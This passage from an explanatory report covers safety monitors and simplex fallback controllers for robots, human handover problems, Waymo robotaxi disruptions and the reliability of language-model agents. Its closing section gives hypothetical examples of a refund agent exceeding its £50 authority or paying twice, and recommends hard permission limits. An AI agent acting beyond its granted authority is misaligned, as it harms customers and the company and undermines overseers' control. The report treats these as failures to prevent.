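The same trade-off appeared in tests of a real pavement robot. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates how sharply the robot's path bends by fitting a circle to nearby points on it. With five points on either side, the monitor followed sharp turns accurately but raised false alarms because of noise. With 30, it filtered out the noise but could underestimate a sharp turn and miss a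 danger. They used 30 on the real robot. One false alarm still occurred when the navigation software redrew the path, but the backup controller took over for only a twentieth of a second.

That false alarm caused almost no disruption because the response was automatic and brief. Designers can therefore set a sensitive threshold for a mild response and a stricter one for calling a person. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this with a small rover that drives along corridors. As the rover approaches an obstacle, its speed limit drops to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1. It stops and waits for an operator only in the closest zone.

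### Letting a simpler controller take over

The rover uses the simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers can check is ready to take over from a complex one that they can't. A decision module determines which controller drives. Lui Sha described the architecture in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), the aim is to combine the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

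Its switching rule depends on what the backup can still rescue. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a backup that only brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. If the delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and can slow by 1.5 metres a second every second, it needs 0.75 metres. Suppose a wall is 0.85 metres away and the decision module runs ten times a second. The robot could still stop in time, but by the next check it will have moved 0.15 metres and have only 0.70 left. The decision module has to switch now.

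The states from which the backup can keep the robot safe form its recoverable region. Engineers have to prove three things:

- the region contains no unsafe state;
- whenever the backup drives from a state inside the region, the next state is also inside it;
- the decision module switches whenever the learned controller's next action would take the robot out of the region.

If the robot starts inside the region, it stays there at every step, whichever controller is driving. The proof doesn't depend on the learned controller's accuracy, so engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining the controller.

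The proof assumes that the backup and the decision module keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash either one and remove the protection. Nesti and colleagues therefore isolated the rover's neural network from its safety software on the same computer, and gave only the network's side internet access. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed, the safety software limited the rover's speed near the walls and the rover finished the course. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to show how often it would fail.

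The real robot may also differ from the one described in the proof. Jäger and colleagues required a parcel robot to stay within 1 metre of its path. In place of a learned controller, they used an ordinary path-following one and reversed its steering to test whether the backup would take over in time. In 4,000 simulated runs with idealised physics, the decision module needed to look only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path. With the same rule, the real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres.

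With a longer lookahead of 15 steps (0.75 seconds), none of the 70 takeovers broke the limit, and the largest deviation was 0.68 metres. By the 3/n rule, this supports a claim of at most about 1 violation in 23 takeovers, assuming that the takeovers were independent and typical. However, the longer lookahead also makes the backup take over earlier and more often than it needs to.

With ten steps, each of the two backup controllers kept the robot within the limit when used alone. When the decision module could choose between them, the robot exceeded the limit in three takeovers. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to direct switches to the faster backup, which can recover from fewer states. Adding a second backup created a new way to fail, much as the second Enactor did at AWS.

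### What the backup can't see

The simplex architecture handles unforeseen mistakes by the learned controller, because the switching rule depends on where the robot is about to go and not on why. Hazards still have to be foreseen, because somebody has to define which states are unsafe and the sensors have to detect them.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a laser-based detector for self-driving cars that comes with a guarantee. It will detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y is at least

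y = kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the detector would be certain to find anything at least 30 centimetres tall at a distance of 10 metres. The surface of a flood is flat, so the guarantee never covers it. A robot with this detector could satisfy every condition of its proof and drive into the water.

The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. It still holds if an obstacle is moving away, because that leaves more room to stop, but not if a cyclist is crossing the road.

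### When stopping is dangerous

Even after a correct alarm, the backup needs a safe state to leave the robot in. Bainbridge (1983) notes in *Ironies of Automation* that operators can't simply shut down some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, and must stabilise them instead. She recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and she argues against building the process if such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

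For a delivery robot, the danger of stopping depends on where it stops and how long help takes to arrive. Suppose 30 robots have stopped in shallow water that is rising by 10 centimetres an hour, and their electronics are 15 centimetres above the surface. An operator who frees six robots an hour will save nine in the hour and a half before the other 21 flood. Reversing to the last dry kerb before stopping would have been a better fallback, but it requires a robot to have a reliable record of where it has been and a way to check that nobody is behind it.

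Unnecessary stops also cause trouble. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, an older design, which could respond only with a full stop, stalled because of an obstacle in the next lane. Their new design lets the safety software use the learned model's estimate of where the lanes are, so it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only eases off the throttle for one in the next lane. With this design, the car completed the route. When an undetected obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned controller alone crashed in all ten runs, while neither design with safety software crashed.

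Safety software that uses a learned model's output can also inherit its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues let their safety software use learned lane detection because lane and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. But both use the same sensor data, and in their test both came from the same network. Fog could make the network miss an obstacle and misjudge its lane, and the car might then only ease off the throttle. The older design would brake because it ignores lanes. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such double faults, and they accept a small loss of robustness for fewer needless stops.

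The system also needs a rule for ending the fallback. Phan and colleagues note that the backup in a traditional simplex system keeps control permanently. Their method returns control to the learned controller only if a simulation shows that doing so won't soon trigger another switch, or if the machine is well inside the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues used a similar margin when balancing a pendulum. Their instability index runs from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge of the recoverable region, and the learned controller regains control only when the index falls below 0.1. Without a gap between the threshold for switching to the backup and the threshold for switching back, control could alternate many times a second.

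### Handing over to a person

The robot is now on a dry step, and a remote operator has to work out what happened. This is the first stage that can deal with a hazard nobody foresaw, because a person looking at the camera image will probably recognise a flood. Robotaxi companies also use remote staff when their cars can't resolve a situation.

Bainbridge explains why such handovers often go badly. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks, including the hardest. Manual skills decline without practice, so an operator who once steered well may be clumsy after months of monitoring. Yet by the time the operator takes over, something unusual has usually gone wrong, and handling it takes more skill than normal.

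The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge observes that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. A remote operator may have only seconds to do the same. Continuous watching doesn't solve this, because laboratory studies showed that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

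Better automation can leave operators less prepared to take over. Suppose an improved vision model cuts calls to an operator from 100 a week to one. The operator gets much less practice, and the remaining call is probably a hard one. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggests some manual control during every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but operators can practise general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems.

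She also objects to letting performance decline gradually, which Madni and Jackson later proposed as a rule of thumb. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously. The two aims are compatible if the machine reports that it is compensating. For example, a robot with a dragging wheel can keep driving as long as its operator sees how much extra power the motor is using.

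Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier research, mostly from process plants and cockpits. A more recent experiment directly tested whether people notice when a trained model is wrong.

### Nurses with a misleading assistant

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo, David Woods and colleagues asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge patients with and without help from an AI system. The study appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Three of its authors describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten real cases from intensive care records and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked under four conditions:

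- with no AI help;
- with a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, as a percentage;
- with notes from the AI that highlighted relevant data;
- with both the prediction and the notes.

All four included a display of vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients who went on to have an emergency than about those who didn't.

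Participants did 53% to 67% better than without help when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages measure the change in concern relative to how well participants told the two groups of patients apart without help. If they normally rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases, 120% worse would mean that the AI moved their concern 3.6 points in the wrong direction, which would more than cancel the difference.

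Adding notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the notes didn't support it. Follow-up analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell a good prediction from a bad one. Yet nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, but nurses who saw its misleading predictions got those cases wrong too.

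A person who reviews a model's output is therefore a poor substitute for an independent spare. The prediction is a shared cause of failure, like the one that defeated the redundancy in the three-channel example. The delivery company should show operators the camera image before the vision model's label and test them on recorded cases in which the label is wrong.

An average would hide this problem. Suppose predictions were either as good as the best in the study, with a gain of about 60%, or as bad as the worst, with a loss of about 108%. If 90% were good, the average would be

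0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 ≈ 43% better,

although nurses would judge one patient in ten far worse than without the AI. The authors accordingly recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting each kind separately.

The experiment is good evidence that a confident wrong prediction can make people miss what they would otherwise have seen. It is weaker evidence of how much harm this causes on a ward, because most participants were students who judged records and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague.

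### Learning the new conditions

After the operator rescues the robot, the company can retrain the vision model on images of the flood. This turns an unforeseen event into a foreseen one, but what the model learns depends on its training examples. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a controller to balance a pendulum. In one, the controller learned from the safe action that a backup substituted for each dangerous one. In the other, it received a penalty for each dangerous action it proposed, even though it never carried the action out.

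In tests of each version from 1,000 random starting positions, controllers that had learned from the replacements proposed a dangerous action every time, while those that had learned from penalties never did. Silently correcting a model's mistakes can therefore leave it just as likely to repeat them.

Phan and colleagues use the same idea after release. While the backup is in control, the learned controller keeps proposing actions in "shadow mode", and a simulation computes what each action would have done. The controller learns from the results before it regains control. This works for any mistake the simulation can reproduce, but the controller could not learn about floods, for example, from a simulation that doesn't include water.

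Rimawi and Todescato's sorting robot learns directly from people as it works. When they turned off the lights above the conveyor belt, the colours looked different to its camera, and the share of objects it sorted by itself fell to zero. It learned the darker colours with human help and recovered. When they turned the lights back on, the share fell to zero again and the robot had to relearn. During the two disruptions, a person had to step in for 44 of 82 objects. The robot adapted without anyone programming it for darkness, but it needed a lot of human help, and people may not have time to give that much help to a whole fleet when many robots meet the same flood.

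The second fall could be a sign of forgetting, in which learning new conditions erases an old skill, although the experiment didn't test for this. Forgetting happens because a model uses the same adjustable numbers for everything it has learned. Imagine a model with only one such number, a brightness threshold above which it labels a patch of ground as pavement:

| Weather | Brightness of pavement | Brightness of road | Threshold halfway between |
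|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Wet | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

If developers retrain the model only on wet streets, the threshold moves from 0.60 to 0.375. On the next dry day, the model labels the road as pavement because the dry road's brightness of 0.50 is above the new threshold. If developers retrained on a mixture of old and new images, they would find that no single threshold works, since a dry road is brighter than wet pavement. The model needs another input, such as whether it is raining. Real networks have far more numbers to adjust, so they can often learn both conditions if the training data includes both. Phan and colleagues found that reusing the original training examples made their controller's learning more stable.

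### Recovering from damage

A robot may also have to adapt to a change in its own body. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues showed in *Robots that can adapt like animals* how a six-legged robot could do this without diagnosing the damage. Before the robot went into use, they simulated the intact robot and built a map of thousands of ways to walk, with a predicted speed for each. After damage to a leg, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed and revised the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this with the next most promising gait, and usually found a working one within about two minutes.

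Nobody had to foresee which leg would break, but the map had to contain a gait that still worked. The robot also needed somewhere safe to experiment. A delivery robot with a failed motor could try new ways of steering on an empty pavement but shouldn't do so beside traffic.

### Releasing the change

Retraining can damage old skills, so a company can release an update to a few robots first and restore the old version if they do badly. Suppose the old version strands a robot once in 1,000 trips and a faulty update strands one ten times in 1,000. If 15 robots try the update for two days at ten trips a day, they make 300 trips, and the company should expect three strandings. Releasing the update to all 300 robots would have caused about 60 over the same two days.

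The company still needs a threshold for withdrawing the update. If it withdraws the update after two strandings, it will catch the faulty update about 80% of the time and needlessly withdraw one as good as the old version about 4% of the time. Waiting for a third stranding would cut false alarms to 0.4% but catch the faulty update only 58% of the time.

A two-day trial in July can't show that the model can no longer recognise ice, so the company has to keep images from every season and test each update on them before release. Even then, the tests cover only conditions the company has already encountered.

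Rollback is harder if each robot learns on its own on the street. The company would soon have 300 different models, each trained on a small share of the fleet's experience, and it could learn little about the others by testing one. It could instead retrain one shared model on examples that all the robots collect. The company would then have a single version to test and restore, but a robot in a flooded street would have to wait for the next release to benefit from what the fleet had learned.

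## What happened when robotaxi fleets met disruptions outside their plans?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, which is mostly a matter of reliability. But disruptions tested the fleet's resilience on several days, when many cars stopped in the road at once or the company took the whole fleet out of service.

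### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five areas. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
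|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The benefit varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less frequent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo produced this comparison itself, but outsiders can check it. The Waymo crashes come from reports the company must file with federal regulators, the data are free to download, and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Human crash rates are harder to measure because people don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters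 lower than the human rate, so the correction can't explain the result.

The comparison has other limits. The human average includes drunk drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. The comparison also leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to support much of a conclusion. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles on these streets, they would average 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and a fleet that was no safer would have a 7% chance of having none.

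For resilience, the table's most important limit is that it includes only crashes. It leaves out a car that waits at a dark traffic light with an ambulance stuck behind it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before it goes. The employee advises the car but doesn't take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

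Waymo gave its own account a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo was slower to give figures. At a meeting with California's Public Utilities Commission on January 9, its representative declined to say how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission a timeline:

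- From noon, some signals were dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling cars because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and cars waited longer for answers.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.
- The next day, it resumed service except where the power was still out.

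Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts the retrievals at 63 or more. The 829 cars averaged about two stops each, so SFCTA is wrong to describe the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic.

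The 96% figure describes how the stops ended, but even a stop that ended well could do harm while it lasted. SFCTA reported that at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Officials told a March 2026 hearing that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

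At that hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. Outsiders need the first figure to draw a recovery curve for the blackout and the second to estimate how large a surge the company could handle next time.

### How the backlog grows

The remote staff had reached saturation. As a hypothetical example of how quickly this can happen, suppose that cars normally send 200 requests an hour and the staff can answer 300. If the requests are independent, the hourly count usually varies by about 14, so more than 300 in an hour would be extremely rare. The company could reasonably think it had plenty of staff.

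A blackout breaks the assumption of independence, because it gives every car the same reason to ask. If requests jump to 1,000 an hour, the queue grows by 700 an hour. After half an hour, 350 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait

350 / 300 hours = 70 minutes.

The company could respond in several ways to the same half-hour surge:

| Response | Longest queue | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|
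| None | 350 | 70 minutes |
| Double the staff | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Have cars ask half as often | 100 | 20 minutes |
| Have cars ask a quarter as often | None | Almost none |
| Stop all new requests after 10 minutes | 117 | 23 minutes |

Halving the number of requests for help shortens the last car's wait by the same amount as doubling the staff, and probably costs far less. But it is safe only if the cars can cross most junctions without help when the traffic lights are out.

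The real queue may have been worse than this estimate. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the third car in a line gets an answer first, it still can't move until the first car does. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggested that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He was speculating about Waymo but says he has seen the problem elsewhere in the industry.

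Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals, and its cars usually handled them, but it hadn't planned for hundreds of cars needing confirmation at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. By Waymo's own timeline, it did so almost an hour after confirmation requests surged. Some of the pressure to adapt came from San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who said he phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles.

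Waymo has since made changes to reduce the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the March hearing that cars there no longer need to send a request at each dark light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank problems by urgency. If these changes work, another blackout of this kind will be a test of robustness, but they are less useful in a disruption that leaves the traffic lights on.

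### The Fourth of July

That disruption came about six months later, on July 4, 2026, when crowds gathered in the north of San Francisco to watch fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed. Waymo confirmed this but didn't say how many cars were affected, according to *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026).

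The drained batteries show that waiting is a limited fallback, because a stationary car still uses power. Suppose a car uses 2 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and heating, and has 8 kilowatt-hours left. It can wait for four hours before its battery is empty, but if it needs 4 kilowatt-hours to reach a charger, it has to leave within two. After that, it will need a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. A company could prevent this by setting a higher minimum battery level for cars that it sends towards a large crowd.

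Many people in the area also lost their phone signal. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get remote help, though it is unclear whether lost signals stopped any of the cars. He estimated that Waymo had a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. After the December blackout, Smith had listed loss of communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars blocking the road as things to plan for.

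It is also unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber told the city's supervisors that stalled Waymos had obstructed key roads and that, by 9 p.m., 66% of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less. But Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure doesn't show what caused the slow traffic. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning Waymo during major events, but even he called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

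Unlike the blackout, this event had a date and place known in advance. Waymo answered the criticism by listing other big events it had served successfully, including the Super Bowl and World Cup matches. Those are evidence that it can handle crowds, but not that it can handle hours of gridlock. The December changes dealt with one particular cause, dark traffic signals, whereas a larger reserve of remote staff and battery charge would have helped no matter what had stopped the cars.

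Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary, asking for rules on autonomous vehicles in emergencies and at major events. He wanted companies to "prove it before you deploy it" and to show that they can "keep people moving" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Waymo could supply some of that proof with a drill. For example, it could have 100 cars request help at once and publish how long the last one waited.

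### Repeated entries into construction zones

The next case is closer to an ordinary reliability problem. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Within days, the company suspended freeway rides nationwide while it updated its software, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo later returned to the freeways, and in November three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

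California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

This failure was already known by November because it had happened before. Waymo had found a fault, changed the software and put the cars back into service, which is how reliability growth is supposed to work. The process failed at confirming that the fix had made the failure rare enough. By the 3/n rule, showing that cars enter no more than 1 closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without an entry. Waymo should count closures rather than cars, since its cars all run the same software.

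Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That is true but weak evidence of safety, because an unsafe car can easily drive among road workers a few times before it hits one. Waymo's crash comparison isn't evidence of safety on freeways either, because it excludes them. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Such testing is a sensible way to collect the missing evidence, as long as the specialist can intervene before the car reaches the workers.

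### Flooded streets and the November storms

Flooded streets, the problem in the delivery robot example, have also disrupted robotaxis. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might not stop for flooded lanes. On May 20, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. By the next day, the company had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio was already paused, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

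Even earlier, on December 25, 2025, five days after the blackout, Waymo briefly stopped its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes. The company therefore knew about this weakness and had practice in responding to it when heavy rain approached the city on November 18, 2026. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced the fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, an online register of incidents. It still had cars on the road when the streets flooded, and one blocked a flooded intersection while another broke down elsewhere in the city. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., after several of its cars had caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*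 (2026).

Five days later, with another storm and unusually high tides approaching, Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m., before the worst of the weather arrived. The company said it was acting "proactively", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Lurie said Waymo had "agreed" to pause, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). Waymo had learned to withdraw sooner than it had the week before, but it had not yet learned how to drive safely through flooded city streets.

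Pauses also affect how Waymo's crash rate compares with the human benchmark. When Waymo suspends service for a storm, its record excludes the miles it would have driven, while the human benchmark uses yearly totals that include people driving in storms. Pausing for a few days a year can't account for an 82% reduction, but the crash rate provides little evidence about safety in the conditions Waymo avoids.

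### Do other companies have the same problem?

The commission asked Waymo whether other companies' cars had also stopped in the blackout, but its answer didn't address the question. The problem began before the blackout. Before California approved commercial robotaxi services in August 2023, San Francisco's transport and fire officials reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic, according to Fortune.

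Waymo appears in most of the recent reports, but without knowing how much each company drives, we can't tell whether it handles disruptions worse than its competitors. A fair comparison would need each company's number of long stops per trip, counted separately for normal days and emergencies, and how long each stop blocked the road. California defines a "stoppage event" and requires companies to report such events, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports.

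### Is pausing the right response?

The case for pausing service is strong when cars would otherwise be stranded in the street. Officials had told residents to stay at home during the blackout and, before the November storm, to avoid unnecessary travel, so fewer people needed rides. The Bay Area's regional trains and the city's light rail also cut service during the blackout. Koopman complained in December that Waymo had paused too late, and Lurie welcomed the early pause in November.

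But operators can pause a fleet early only if they have warning, as they do when a storm is forecast. An earthquake would strike with the whole fleet on the road, perhaps with the phone network down, a case Koopman raised after the blackout. The cars would then have to get out of the way without remote help. Ordering them back to base is not enough either, since some of Waymo's own facilities lost power in December.

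Pausing a robotaxi fleet also shifts the problem to whoever has to carry its passengers. Suppose that on a stormy day, buses, trains and human drivers could carry 5,000 more people than usual. If robotaxis normally carry 3,000, the city can manage without them. If they carry 20,000, then 15,000 people have no ride. The robotaxi company could respond the same way in both cases, and its availability over the year might be 99% in both, but in the second case the city has become brittle.

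If robotaxis put taxi and ride-hailing drivers out of work, those drivers won't be available on the day the robotaxis stop. This is the best argument against relying on pauses, and it will become stronger as the fleets grow. According to Smith, a federal advisory committee recommended in 2024 that planners consider how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations. After the blackout, a spokesman for the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, called the technology "premature and dangerous". But the union has jobs to protect, and the crash record is a strong reason to allow robotaxis on the road on ordinary days.

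Pausing early is probably the right choice for a fleet that can't yet recognise floods reliably, provided the company can clear its cars from the road first. In May 2026, at the request of the Public Utilities Commission's staff, Waymo submitted more details on how it would keep riders safe during operational disruptions, according to a CPUC letter (2026). A city that expects robotaxis to carry many of its people also has to know how many buses and drivers it could call on when the robotaxis stop, and to keep paying for that backup in years when nothing goes wrong.

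## Do the methods carry over to language-model agents?

A robotaxi company can count miles and crashes, but the failures of language-model agents, which act on computer systems, are harder to count. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a goal, chooses a step such as searching a database or sending an email, reads the result, and continues until it reports that the job is finished. The programs it uses for these steps are called tools. Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to handle complaints about late parcels. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, pays the refund and writes to the customer.

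### What an average success rate hides

Developers usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tries, and the tries are independent, it succeeds on all of five tries only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time, but it succeeds at least once 99.999% of the time. A developer who keeps the best of five tries will see an agent that almost never fails, while a customer who complains five times has a 41% chance of at least one mistake.

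The same average could come from an agent that always handles nine kinds of complaint correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. That agent is easier to manage, because the company can send the tenth kind to a person.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². It scores 1 if it succeeds or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It belongs to a set of twelve metrics in four groups:

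- consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at a similar cost;
- robustness: whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it will succeed;
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the other 26. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The team also tested the agents with reworded instructions, altered data formats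 and tools that failed with a probability of 20%.

Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled the tool faults well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

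Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But good calibration alone isn't enough for a company to decide which answers to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. On GAIA, the models' ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones had not noticeably improved, and it was worse in some of the latest models.

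The overall score leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm. It therefore misses a clear improvement in recent models, which broke rules much less often. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and developers have released stronger models since. The study is good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically rise with accuracy, but weaker evidence of how reliable current agents are at other work.

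### Four levels of failure

To fix an agent, engineers also need to know where it failed. Pan and colleagues distinguish four levels, illustrated here with the refund agent:

| Level | What goes wrong | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model, its data or the supporting software | The agent retrieves last year's refund policy | Check the date and source of each document |
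| Operating loop | The agent's sequence of checks, actions and stops | A payment times out, so the agent tries again and pays twice | Limit retries and check the account first |
| Conduct | An action breaks a rule or exceeds the agent's authority | The agent refunds £500 when its limit is £50 | Make the payment system refuse |
| Network or governance | The connections between agents, or the way people supervise them | A checking agent sees only the first agent's summary, which omits a key fact | Give the checker the original records |

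One incident can involve several levels. The operating-loop level covers whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, and the conduct level covers whether its actions stayed within its authority. An agent could complete every check and still pay too much. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its authority as if it were "an untrusted service account". An instruction not to spend more than £50 may influence the agent, but a payment system that rejects larger sums works even if the agent ignores the instruction.

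Some researchers keep FMEA, FRACAS and reliability growth models for language-model agents but redefine some of the terms. Stress, which for a machine might be heat or vibration, now means reworded requests, corrupted memory or misleading documents. Repair can mean retraining the model, revising a policy or tightening permissions. If a system changes itself and keeps the change, they count that as a repair too and give it its own version number and tests.

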